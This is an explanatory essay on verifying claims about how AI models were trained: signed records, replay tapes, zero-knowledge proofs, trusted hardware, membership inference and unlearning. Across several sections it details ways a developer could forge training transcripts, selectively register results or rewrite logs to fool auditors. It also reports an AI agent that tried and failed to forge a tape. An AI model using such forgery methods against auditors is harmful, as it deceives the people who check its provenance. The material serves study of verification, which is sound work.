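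Extra signatures may add no evidence that a statement is true. If a distributor and an online marketplace also sign the dataset, the hospital seems to have three parties that agree, but the other two may just be repeating what the developer told them. *Stored Is Not Supported* calls this false corroboration, and treats two claims as independent only if each traces back to at least one accepted source and the two share no accepted source.

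That is a useful minimum, but it isn't enough for the relabelling test. Two teams that share no sources can still make the same mistakes, for example because they learned to read X-rays the same way. If shared habits led the second team to pass half of the bad datasets instead of a tenth, a pass would raise the probability only to 760/860, or about 0.88.

### Does signing make false statements rarer?

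Defenders of signed records reasonably argue that a signature makes a statement more likely to be true, because it shows whom to blame if the statement is false, and people take more care over statements they cannot later disown. *SCITT Architecture* (Birkholz, 2025), a draft internet standard for statements about products and their components, makes this argument. Signers register their statements in a public log, which keeps a permanent history that anyone with access can examine. The draft concedes that this does not stop dishonest signers, but says that it "holds them accountable", which gives reputable signers a reason to review their statements before signing. Some philosophers go further and hold that giving one's word is itself a reason for belief, but the argument from accountability does not depend on that view.

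If the reply is right, developers with wrong labels will sign less often than those with correct labels. Suppose 95% of developers with correct labels sign, but only half of those with wrong labels do. The hospital then sees 760 signed datasets with correct labels and 100 with wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.9, and the probability that a signed dataset's labels are correct rises to about 0.88.

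Signing could also help by prompting developers to check their labels, even if the ratio stays at 1. Suppose every developer has to sign and, knowing this, 60 of the 200 with bad labels check and correct them first. Now 860 of the 1,000 datasets are right, so the hospital can start from a probability of 0.86. A signature on a particular dataset still doesn't change the odds that its labels are right, because every dataset has one.

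How far the ratio rises above 1 depends first on whether developers know that their labels are wrong. If 120 of the 200 don't know, they will sign in good faith, however severe the penalty for lying. Even if the other 80 all refuse and every developer with good labels signs, the probability that a signer's labels are good reaches only 800/920, or about 0.87, well below the 0.97 from the relabelling test. A penalty for carelessness could raise it more, because developers would have a reason to check their labels.

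Developers who know a statement is false will weigh the gain from signing it against the risk. Suppose the false statement brings in $1 million and being caught costs $5 million. If the developer cares only about money, lying pays if the chance of being caught is below 20%. A signature makes it easy to prove who made the statement, but somebody still has to look at the images and notice that the labels are wrong. If nobody is likely to look, the signature becomes weaker evidence that the statement is true.

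A developer risks little by signing a vague statement such as "our labels are of high quality", because almost nothing could show it to be false. It must also be possible to hold the responsible person to account. Oda acknowledges that a buyer of data could pass it on through a colluding partner. The ledger can extend responsibility one step beyond the buyer, but not reliably any further.

Harsher penalties are not always better. If they are severe enough, developers with good labels may also refuse to sign, because they can't be certain that the labels are good. If half of the developers with good labels and half of those with bad labels refuse, the ratio is 1 again.

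The final standard, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in June 2026, states that registering a statement proves only that the issuer produced it. It treats liability and damage to reputation as outside its scope, so the deterrent against false statements depends on what courts, customers and auditors do.

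The IETF document also warns that issuers can register some statements and withhold others. This can weaken even good evidence. Suppose a developer with bad labels commissions the relabelling test ten times, each time on a new random sample, and registers only a pass. Each test has a 10% chance of passing the bad dataset, so the chance of at least one pass in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A developer with good labels is almost certain to get a pass. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 9.5 to about 1.5, and the hospital's probability falls from 0.97 to about 0.86, even though every signature in the log is valid and the registered result is true. The hospital could protect itself by accepting only tests that the developer registered before running them, so that a missing result would be visible.

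## Showing that a training run took place as described

The claim that this run produced this model is about a calculation, so the hospital doesn't have to take the developer's word for it. Researchers have found ways to check such a claim without repeating the whole run. A checker can replay parts of it, the developer can give a mathematical proof that the calculation was done as claimed, or the run can happen on hardware that reports which program it ran.

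### The claim in exact terms

At each step of training, the program takes a small group of examples, called a batch, and works out how the model's error on them would change if each weight changed slightly. It then adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error. Many programs also keep running averages from earlier steps, called the optimiser state, to smooth these adjustments.

Write W₀ for the starting weights, B₀, B₁, B₂ and so on for the batches in order, s for the optimiser state, and f for the code that performs one step. The developer's claim is then:

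(Wₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = f(Wₜ, sₜ, Bₜ) for every step t, and the last weights are W, the published model.

If the X-ray developer uses 100 images per batch and goes through its 100,000 images 20 times, the claim consists of 20,000 such equations. If they all hold, running the code on W₀ and these batches produces W, no matter who runs it or when.

This claim is narrower than "we trained only on these images". Every equation would still hold if the developer had secretly trained on another hospital's images, called the result W₀, and run 20,000 honest steps from there.

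The obvious check is to repeat the run, but this takes as much computation as the original training, and an honest repeat may not give the same weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant figures, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is lost to rounding, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among many small units that can finish in a different order each time. A checker must either tolerate small differences, which a forger could exploit, or force both runs to add in the same order, which slows them down.

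### Replaying parts of a transcript

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme for settling disputes over who trained a model. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with a list of the examples in each batch, hashes of those examples, and the training settings. A verifier loads one saved set of weights, repeats the steps up to the next set, and accepts if the result is close enough. To save computation, the verifier replays only the largest updates in each pass through the data, because honest updates tend to be small and a forger who skips work usually has to make a large jump somewhere.

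Their analysis suggested that forging a transcript would take at least as much work as training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) reports that later researchers found weaknesses in the scheme. For example, a forger could choose convenient starting weights or manufacture batches that pushed the weights where the forger wanted them.

Choi and colleagues also address a harder problem than false claims of ownership. Someone who falsely claims to own a model wants to avoid the cost of training, but a developer hiding forbidden data has already paid that cost and may be willing to spend more. They therefore have the developer hash all the examples together with a number it chooses, and the result fixes both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of one example gives a completely different order, so the developer cannot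 design an example for a particular moment in the run.

The other check works because a model temporarily does unusually well on examples it has just seen. The verifier compares the model's error on a sample of training examples before and after the segment in which the developer says it used them. In experiments with GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, the improvement appeared in the right segment. Testing 1% of the examples took 1.3% as much computation as the training.

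This can show that the developer used the declared examples, but the verifier cannot test for examples it doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues could detect additions by retraining a segment, though they concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected. The verifier also has to see the data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues offer the checks as a first proposal and do not claim to have proved them secure.

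An auditor with enough compute to repeat the full run can do a stronger check. In *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism*, the auditor retrains the model and, if the result differs from the developer's, the two search for the first step where the runs diverged. They compare weights halfway through the run, then halfway through the part that contains the first difference, and so on. For a run of 20,000 steps, 15 comparisons are enough to find that step. This works only if both sides control the rounding differences between their machines.

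### How Training Witnesses works

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, move the replay into the training run itself. Software beside the training program keeps a signed log, which they call a tape, and checks random steps as they happen:

1. Before training, the software records hashes of the starting weights, the optimiser state and the update code, with a random number that identifies this attempt.
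2. At each step, it records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser state and the batch. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and state.
3. It then computes a pseudo-random number from the records so far, which decides whether to replay this step. By now the developer has committed itself to a result and cannot cheat only on steps that will escape.
4. If the number selects the step, the software runs the registered code on the same inputs and compares the results.
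5. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous record, and replaces the signing key with a new one for the next step.

Each record contains the hash of the one before, so changing an old record breaks the chain from that point on. A verifier later reads the tape once from beginning to end, without training anything. It checks the signatures and the chain, that each step began with the weights and state left by the previous step, and that the software replayed the steps selected by the random numbers. It also checks that the published weights match a set of weights recorded on the tape.

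Copying all of a model's billions of weights at every step would slow training badly, so the software computes a sketch instead. It multiplies each table of weights by a fixed, narrow, randomly generated table and hashes the product. If the narrow table has 20 columns, then in exact arithmetic, changing a row of weights without changing the sketch requires altering at least 21 numbers in that row.

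### How many bad steps does random replay catch?

Suppose the software replays each step with probability p, independently of the others, and the developer cheats on k steps. All k escape replay with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of replaying at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Liu and Sharma replay 1% of steps in their tests, which gives these chances:

| Bad steps | Chance of replaying at least one |
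|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 230 | 90% |
| 460 | 99% |

The formula does not include the length of the run, so a developer that cheats on 100 steps is as likely to be caught in a run of 20,000 steps as in one of a million. If the X-ray developer adds 5,000 undeclared images, 100 to a batch, it needs 50 bad steps and escapes detection about 60% of the time. Replaying 5% of steps would reduce that to about 8%, but would require five times as many replays.

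### What the theorems guarantee

The calculation assumes that the software recognises every bad step it replays. Liu and Sharma prove two theorems relevant to this assumption. Completeness means that an honest run always passes. Soundness means that a tape with k bad steps passes with probability at most εᵏ, for some ε below 1, and that a model not on the tape has a negligible chance of passing.

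The value of ε depends on how the developer cheats. The replay compares the whole optimiser state, so if cheating left the state wrong, ε is 1 − p and the table above is a proved guarantee. A developer could instead leave the state alone and edit only the weights, in a way that keeps the sketch the same. The replay would then detect the edit only if it changed the single weight that the replay picks at random to compare.

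That guarantee is very weak for a large model. With 2 billion weights and a 20-column sketch, an edit might change only 21 weights, so a random pick would hit one of them about once in 100 million tries. The software must also have selected the step for replay, so the guaranteed chance of detection is about 1 in 10 billion per bad step. Ordinary training on an undeclared batch would almost certainly change the sketch, because it changes weights throughout the model. The guarantee is so low because the theorem must also cover a developer that plans the edit carefully.

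The experiments are more encouraging than this bound. On a model with 100 million weights, Liu and Sharma searched for edits that would change the model's behaviour on chosen texts without changing the sketch. The sketch detected every attempt they plotted. They also inserted, removed and replaced training sequences, and the detection rates matched the simple sum almost exactly. At the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model, detection was nearly certain. However, they spread the tampering evenly through the run, which maximises the number of steps where replay could detect it. A developer that packed the same data into a few batches would be more likely to escape detection.

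The system also adds little to training time and memory use. Training a 2.02-billion-weight model on two GPUs with it took at most 1.19 times as long and 1.11 times as much memory as ordinary training, so a ten-day run would take up to twelve days. Liu and Sharma measured time and memory use for models from 100 million weights up to that size. The largest models are hundreds of times bigger and are trained on thousands of processors, and nobody has yet tested the method at that scale.

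### What the hospital must trust in a tape

The replays happen on the developer's own computers, so their reliability depends heavily on the program that performs and signs them. Liu and Sharma hide the program's keys and workings in scrambled code and make what they call an engineering assumption that the developer cannot imitate it. In a limited test, they gave an AI coding agent running Kimi K3 eight hours to forge a tape, and it failed. They did not commission a full professional audit. Their proofs assume a stronger arrangement, in which the signing program supplies a cryptographic proof of its own work, but they chose scrambled code because it is faster.

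The developer must also have only one attempt. If it could abandon any run in which replay found a bad step and start again, it would eventually complete a run in which replay found none. Liu and Sharma estimate that this would take about 100 full training runs at a 1% replay rate. The sampling calculation gives that figure for a developer with about 460 bad steps. A developer with 100 bad steps would need fewer than three runs on average, so somebody has to register each attempt and count an abandoned run as a failure.

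Data could also be hidden in the update code. A program that contained a million images would not need to receive them as batches. The system therefore measures the size of the compiled code, and the verifier should reject code too large for its stated purpose.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

With a zero-knowledge proof, the hospital would not have to trust any software on the developer's machines. The developer convinces others that it performed a stated calculation correctly while keeping chosen inputs, such as patients' images, secret. For a training step, it works roughly as follows:

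1. The developer publishes commitments to the data and weights. Like hashes, these are short values that prevent it from changing the inputs later.
2. It rewrites the step as a long list of equations between whole numbers, calculated modulo a prime (so that the numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock).
3. It computes every intermediate value in the step. Together these values must satisfy all the equations.
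4. It answers random challenges about the values. If any equation fails, its answers will almost certainly be inconsistent. The challenges can come from a hash function, so the finished proof is a file that anyone can check.

Freivalds' algorithm is a classic example of how checking a calculation can take much less computation than repeating it. Suppose the developer says that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. If each table has 1,000 rows and columns, repeating the multiplication takes a billion small multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether A(Br) = Cr, which takes about 3 million. If C is wrong, the two sides are very unlikely to match. Proof systems for neural networks use related methods to check the multiplications that make up most of training.

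*zkDL* (2023) claimed to be the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) says that such systems typically prove the whole sequence of training steps from the data and a random seed.

These proofs are quick to check but slow to make. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected proving times in November 2026. The largest models with a proved training step had 3 to 13 billion weights, and the steps were low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. Proving one step took 122 to 249 seconds on a data-centre GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, so proving 10,000 steps would take between two and four weeks on one GPU. Pre-training a large model takes far bigger steps and usually many more of them.

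Proving a training run takes a lot of computation, partly because AI processors are built to multiply numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while some proof systems need numbers of about 256 bits. The developer also has to account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that a single fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights used about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fitted on one 80-gigabyte processor only because the prover handled one layer at a time.

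Some newer systems are faster. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step and a final check of under 200 milliseconds. Xia and colleagues could not find the model's size in that work, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

The rewritten calculation also differs slightly from ordinary training because most proof systems replace the GPU's rounded arithmetic with whole-number approximations. Akgül and colleagues found that the approximation raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3%. The proof would not apply to weights from an ordinary GPU run, so the developer has to publish the weights from the approximate calculation.

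The hospital must trust the mathematical assumptions behind the proof and the translation of the training program into equations. If the translator left out a step in which the developer altered the images, the proof would still be valid for the remaining equations. Somebody has to compare the equations with the program, which is a problem for developers who treat their methods as trade secrets. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs do not hide the training procedure, because it is built into the program that checks them.

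*zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses the label "proof of training" for a proof that a committed model reaches a stated result on inputs that an auditor chooses, not for a proof about the training run. For a 13-billion-weight model, the proof took 131 seconds for one 512-token test, regardless of how long the training had lasted. It is so much faster because it leaves out the training data. Such a proof could help the hospital with its question about performance, but two developers with completely different training data could both pass.

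### A proposal for the largest models

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that the high overhead of zero-knowledge proofs of training comes from how earlier systems work and is not inherent in such proofs. Governments increasingly regulate models by the amount of computation used to train them, and currently rely on developers to report that amount.

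In their design, the developer proves only what an auditor asks about. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights. During the run, it publishes Merkle roots of six intermediate tables in each layer at every step. A device on the network separately hashes the messages that pass between machines. Without this device, every record would come from the developer, who could invent a consistent set for a run that never happened.

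The auditor then picks a step, a table and some random entries in it. The developer repeats the step on its own GPUs and supplies the values. A proof shows that they match the published roots and that the arithmetic is right, including the GPU's rounding. Freivalds' shortcut doesn't work here because the two sides of the test round differently even when the answer is correct. The auditor instead checks a sample of 4,605 entries. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 1 in 10²⁰. If only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the same sample misses them all 63% of the time.

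Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. Most of the increase comes from making the GPUs add numbers in a fixed order. The estimate excludes proofs, but the auditor would request few of them. They estimate that one full proof of a training step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours.

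They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, if researchers make progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward half of training, which computes the weight changes, for a full language model in the GPU's own arithmetic. Nobody has done this yet, and if it proves infeasible, they would have to redesign the protocol. The title's "is possible" is therefore a reasoned forecast about a system that nobody has built.

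The design also doesn't yet cover much of how developers now train their leading models, including mixture-of-experts architectures, which use only some of their weights for each word, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. The team expect hardware faults to cause roughly 100 to 1,000 silent computing errors in an honest run of this size. An auditor cannot tell a single such error from deliberate tampering, so a dishonest developer could blame its changes on faulty chips.

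### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from other software on the same machine and can report which code it runs. It is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof because the program does its ordinary calculation. The X-ray developer could use one as follows:

1. The processor hashes the training program as it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
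2. The program hashes the images, labels and starting weights as it reads them, trains the model, and hashes the final weights.
3. The processor puts the measurement and the program's hashes into a report, adds a random number from the verifier to show that the report is fresh, and signs it with a key traceable to the manufacturer.
4. The verifier appraises the report and tells the hospital what it found.

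RFC 9334, the RATS architecture with the passport comparison, also names what the parties exchange in these last two steps. The signed report is called evidence. The verifier compares it with endorsements, in which the manufacturer vouches for its chips, and with reference values, such as the expected hash of the training program. It applies an appraisal policy, which might reject a processor with outdated firmware, and issues an attestation result. The hospital then applies its own policy to decide whether the result is good enough to justify buying a medical product.

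If the reference hash comes only from the developer, a match shows that the developer ran the program it said it would run, but not what that program does. To establish that, an independent reviewer has to read the source code, build the program from it, and confirm that the result has the same hash.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* summarises what the processor certifies as Output = Program(Input). The measurement covers the program but not the input data, so if the program skipped the hashing in step 2, the report would not show which images it had read. Akgül and colleagues similarly write that trusted hardware alone cannot settle disputes over which data a developer used, and they combine it with provenance records and zero-knowledge proofs.

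Trusted hardware can also attest to properties of a dataset without revealing it. A reviewed program could count the images, look for duplicates, and calculate what share are labeled "pneumonia". The processor would sign the results together with the dataset's Merkle root. The hospital could then learn, for example, that 30% of the images have that label without seeing any patient's X-ray. It still wouldn't know whether 30% of the patients had pneumonia, because the program only counts labels.

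All of this depends on trusting the manufacturer. Anyone who obtained its keys could sign reports from processors that do not exist, and a design flaw could let other software interfere with the protected program. A hospital may accept that risk from a large chipmaker, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think rival governments would find it harder to accept, because a handful of companies make these chips and keep the designs secret.

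Physical access to the server is a greater problem for training claims than for the usual uses of this technology. A company that rents a cloud server wants protection from the server's operator, who has little reason to take the machine apart. A developer making claims about its own training may own the machine, and it would gain from a false report. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which could recover the keys that sign such reports by placing equipment costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. The hospital would therefore have more reason to believe a report from a data centre that an independent company runs and guards.

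### Where the starting weights came from

None of these methods removes the gap that W₀ leaves, although some narrow it. Jia and colleagues require the developer either to start from random weights, which the verifier tests statistically, or to supply an earlier proof for the starting weights. That proof may in turn depend on another, and the longer the chain of proofs, the less likely a verifier is to accept an honest one. If it accepts each honest proof 95% of the time, it accepts a chain of three only 86% of the time. Choi and colleagues' method of deriving W₀ from the dataset's hash is stronger, but it works only for a model trained from scratch.

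Liu and Sharma make no claim about where the starting weights, W₀, came from. They give W₀ to the verifier and assume that inspection would reveal any large amount of hidden information. That assumption is doubtful for a model that has already been trained, because nobody can simply read a training set off its weights. Akgül and colleagues start from a public model, so everyone at least knows which model it was.

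The X-ray developer probably started from a general image model someone else had trained, because this usually gives better results with only 100,000 images. If so, to be accurate, the developer would have to name that model, state that it was fine-tuned on these images, and drop the word "only".

### What the batches mean, and whether there were other runs

Replay, zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware do not detect a mislabeled training image, because a correct training step uses whatever label is in the file. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest proving that a public classifier flags no more than a stated share of the data as, for example, dangerous content. This would show how the classifier labeled the data, but those labels can be wrong.

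Theory also limits how such proofs can include human judgement. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves, in a standard theoretical model, that no zero-knowledge method works for all calculations that depend on outside answers, such as a person's opinion or the result of a laboratory experiment. A method does exist if the outside source signs each answer. So radiologists could sign their labels, and the X-ray developer could prove that it trained on exactly those labels without revealing them. The hospital would still have to decide whether the radiologists were right.

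A valid proof of one run also does not rule out others. The developer might have trained 50 models and published the proof for the one it liked best. The hospital may care only because the best of 50 test results is likely to overstate the model's performance. A regulator that limits training would care much more, because a developer could provide a perfect record of a permitted run while training a forbidden model on other machines.

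To rule that out, inspectors need evidence about the computers as well as the model. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes using devices to record network traffic in a data centre, then checking random samples of records that the operator had committed to in advance. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* would let inspectors confirm, without learning the operator's secrets, that a data centre is not training a frontier model. It relies on a property that ordinary use of finished models naturally has and that frontier training cannot have. Both proposals cover only the data centres inspectors know about, so someone would also have to track where the chips go.

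## Showing that data were not used

Suppose another hospital, St Anne's, refused to share its chest X-rays, and the X-ray developer states, "We did not train on any image from St Anne's." To support this denial, the developer has to account for everything that went into the model, whereas one recorded training step would be enough to show that it had used a particular image. A record that omits a batch can pass every hash and signature check and still support a false denial.

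### Precision and recall

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the precision of a developer's list of training data from its recall. Precision is the share of the listed data that the developer used, and recall is the share of the data it used that appears on the list. If the developer trained on its own 100,000 images and 25,000 from St Anne's but lists only its own, precision is 100% because it used everything on the list, and recall is 80% because the list covers 100,000 of the 125,000 images.

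The denial about St Anne's and the word "only" in the developer's original statement are both claims about recall. Shen and colleagues write that recall is very difficult to verify unless the checker knows which data to test for. St Anne's can look for its own images, but a buyer who wants to know whether the list is complete doesn't know what to look for. Shen and colleagues also found that no current policy requires developers to answer queries about whether a particular item was in the training data.

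A developer can adapt a Merkle tree to prove that a record is absent. It sorts the records by hash before building the tree, then reveals the two records that a St Anne's image would fall between. If those two are neighbours and the whole tree is sorted, the image is not in the tree. But this establishes only what is in the tree the developer published, and the developer could have trained on other data.

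### How an exclusion query works

Training Witnesses, the system that signs a tape of a training run and replays random steps, links the list of data to the run. Liu and Sharma designed it to answer exclusion queries, which check that a sample was not used in training.

The software is designed for text, which a language model receives as a sequence of numbers called tokens. It computes a short value for every stretch of, say, 32 consecutive tokens. For example, with stretches of three tokens and the sequence 4, 7, 2, 9, the first value is 4 × 100 + 7 × 10 + 2 = 472. To get the next value, the software drops the 4, multiplies the remaining 72 by 10 and adds 9, which gives 729. This method, called a rolling hash, is fast because it computes each value from the previous one. The real version uses a different multiplier and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime.

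A verifier computes the same values for the suspect text and looks for them on the tape. Identical passages always give identical values, so if nothing matches, the passage did not enter a recorded batch in that form. A match is slightly less certain because two different passages can occasionally share a value. For the X-ray model, the software could record a hash of each image instead.

The search covers only recorded batches, so it depends on the replays to catch unrecorded data. If the developer adds a St Anne's image to a batch without recording it, replaying that step with the recorded batch gives a different result. Replays would almost certainly catch a thousand such images scattered through the run, but they could easily miss a single one. If the developer goes through its data 20 times, that image affects 20 steps, and at a replay rate of 1% the chance of replaying any of them is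 about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). To raise it to 95%, the software would have to replay about 14% of all steps. The tape is therefore much better evidence that the developer did not use St Anne's whole archive than that it did not use one patient's scan.

A model's weights don't list the data it was trained on, so showing that data were not used requires more than the model. Liu and Sharma claim full protection, including against a developer that falsely says it withheld a sample, only when the verifier can also see the training data. With only the model and the tape, a verifier can check the tape for texts it already has, such as the questions in a published test, but it cannot tell what the other values on the tape represent. If it also has the data, it can recompute every value, confirm that the data account for all of them, and inspect the examples themselves.

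Liu and Sharma compared their tape with a statistical check by Choi and colleagues, which looks for a model's temporary improvement on examples it has just seen. When Liu and Sharma added undeclared sequences to a run, the tape detected them reliably but the check did not, because the declared examples still produced the expected improvement. The check is therefore good evidence that the declared data were used, but poor evidence that no other data were.

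### How excluded data can still shape a model

Even if an exclusion query correctly finds no St Anne's images on the tape, they may have influenced the model.

The easiest way for a developer to evade exact matching is to change the files. If the developer crops each X-ray or brightens one pixel, the hash no longer matches. For text compared in 32-token windows, changing one token in every 32 is enough. Shen and colleagues mention a US court ruling that let data owners inspect a developer's training data, and warn that an inspector who searched for exact strings would miss typos, paraphrases and translations. The inspector could instead compare images by appearance, but somebody would have to decide how similar two images must be to count as a match. X-rays of two healthy chests can look much alike, so a loose threshold would flag X-rays of other hospitals' patients, while a strict one would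 miss altered copies.

St Anne's data could also have entered through the starting weights. The general image model that the developer probably started from may have learned from teaching material that St Anne's once put online, and the tape of the X-ray run would contain none of those images. Finding St Anne's data in the record of any one earlier model in the chain would show that they were used, but to support its denial the developer needs a complete record for every earlier model, back to random weights.

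Content can also arrive through distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. The developer might use a commercial model to label its images or to generate artificial X-rays of rare conditions. If that model was trained on St Anne's images, some of what it learned from them can pass into the new data, even though every file is new.

Finally, there may have been an earlier run that nobody recorded. Suppose the developer trained a trial model on St Anne's images, used it to find and remove 10,000 badly labelled images from its own collection, and then deleted the model. The record of the later run would be accurate at every step and would include no St Anne's images. A patient who had refused consent might reasonably say that the developer had used her scan anyway.

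The developer could avoid most of these problems by claiming less. A tape can support the statement "No file on St Anne's list entered this run, which started from the following public model", as far as the replay rate allows, but not the broader statement "Our model owes nothing to St Anne's".

### Looking for traces in the finished model

If St Anne's has no access to the developer's records, it can try membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a particular example was in its training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they have trained on, so the simplest test is to measure the model's error on the example and infer that the example was used if the error is low enough.

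Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that such a test cannot give convincing evidence of use. St Anne's would have to show that the test has a low false positive rate, meaning that it would rarely indicate use if the developer had left the image out. To measure that rate, someone would have to train models without the image and count the false positives. Outsiders can't do this because they don't know the rest of the training data, and retraining a large model costs too much.

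One substitute researchers have tried is to test the model on newer data that it cannot have trained on, but newer data differ in other ways. St Anne's latest X-rays might come from a new machine, for example. Another is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text changes what other people write. They imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on her books would still find "Harry Potter" more familiar, because the web is full of reviews and fan pages about him. Some authors who sued OpenAI cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books as evidence. Zhang and colleagues doubt this evidence for the same reason, since ChatGPT might have learned enough from Wikipedia to write the summaries.

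Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often wrongly identify close neighbours of a training example as training examples. A positive result for a medical image from St Anne's might therefore mean only that the developer trained on similar scans from elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues do accept some tests, including one that the data owner prepares in advance. Before releasing any images, St Anne's could choose one of 1,000 faint patterns at random and add it to each image as a marker, called a canary. Later it would put each of the 1,000 patterns on test images and rank the patterns by the model's error. If the model has no connection with the chosen pattern, that pattern has at most a 10 in 1,000, or 1%, chance of ranking in the top ten. The calculation holds only if the choice of pattern has not affected any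 other data the developer might have used. Watermarked text can give similar evidence, and so can a model that reproduces long passages word for word.

These tests can support an accusation much better than a denial. Suppose a test detects 30% of cases where the data were used and gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where they were not. A negative result is then about 1.4 times (0.95/0.70) as likely if the developer did not use the data as if it did. If St Anne's had started with a probability of 0.80 that the denial was true, a negative result would raise it only to about 0.84.

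### Recognising a model by the order of its data

An outsider who knows the order in which a developer used its data can run a stronger test. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that language models memorize later training examples slightly better than earlier ones. Developers normally shuffle their data, so the order is random, and a model unconnected to the training run would do better on later examples only by chance. The test therefore gives an exact p-value, the probability that an unconnected model would show a pattern at least as strong, so the outsider doesn't have to guess a false positive rate.

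The effect is tiny, with correlations typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried it on more than 40 models adapted from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the p-value was about 1 in 100 million or less. In three of those six, the adapted models had become much worse at predicting text, which suggests that hiding a model's ancestry through adaptation damages the model.

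The test also revealed what looks like a false provenance record. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped, which many researchers use, was trained on a dataset with duplicates removed, but its behaviour matched the training order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. If the documentation had been signed, checking the signature would not have exposed this discrepancy.

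The test shows whether a model descends from a particular training run, not whether it used particular data. A model trained separately on the same data in a different order shows almost no correlation, so St Anne's could not use the test to search for its images. The test would be more useful for checking starting weights, since it could reveal that a model described as trained from scratch was built from a public one. It would first have to be adapted to image models, and the public model's developer would have to disclose the training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer unwilling to disclose the full order could disclose it for only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

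### Claims that a model has forgotten

A patient may withdraw consent after training, and the developer may then say that it has removed her image's influence from the model. Researchers call such removal machine unlearning. The reliable method is to retrain without the image. Other methods use less computation by adjusting the existing weights to approximate the result of retraining.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can verify such a claim from the weights, because different data can lead to the same weights. Each training step averages the changes computed from the images in a batch. Suppose the patient's image would change one weight by 2 and the other image in the batch would change it by 6, for an average of 4. Two other images that would change it by 3 and 5 would have the same effect.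 A real model has far too many weights for other images to match the average exactly for every one, but a verifier has to tolerate small differences because of rounding.

A developer could therefore leave its model unchanged and rewrite its training log, replacing each batch that contained the patient's image with another that had nearly the same effect. This is easier than forging a log for a stolen model, because the developer already has the genuine log and needs to change only a few steps. Thudi and colleagues demonstrated such replacements on standard models and datasets. They conclude that a developer's only auditable claim is that it ran a particular unlearning procedure, and that outsiders must be able to examine how it did so.

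Later researchers have questioned how well the forgeries would work. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured ordinary rounding differences for several kinds of network and compared them with the errors that forged batches leave. The forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who based the tolerance on measured rounding differences would catch them. They also describe work by Baluta and colleagues, who would accept no difference at all. That is possible if the verifier has the original hardware and software, but often the verifier won't have them.

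*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) examines how much of the space of possible examples could stand in for a given one within a tolerance ε. Under mild assumptions, that share shrinks in proportion to ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of values describing an example and r depends on the model. If d − r is 10, making the tolerance ten times tighter cuts the share to at most about 1/100,000 of what it was. The forger can still search for a substitute, but it would probably look unusual beside genuine data, which an auditor could test for.

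These replies make forged logs less worrying, but they all require a log to examine, so they don't help a verifier who has only the weights. The log should also be made during training, as a Witnesses tape is, so that the developer cannot replace a batch afterwards.

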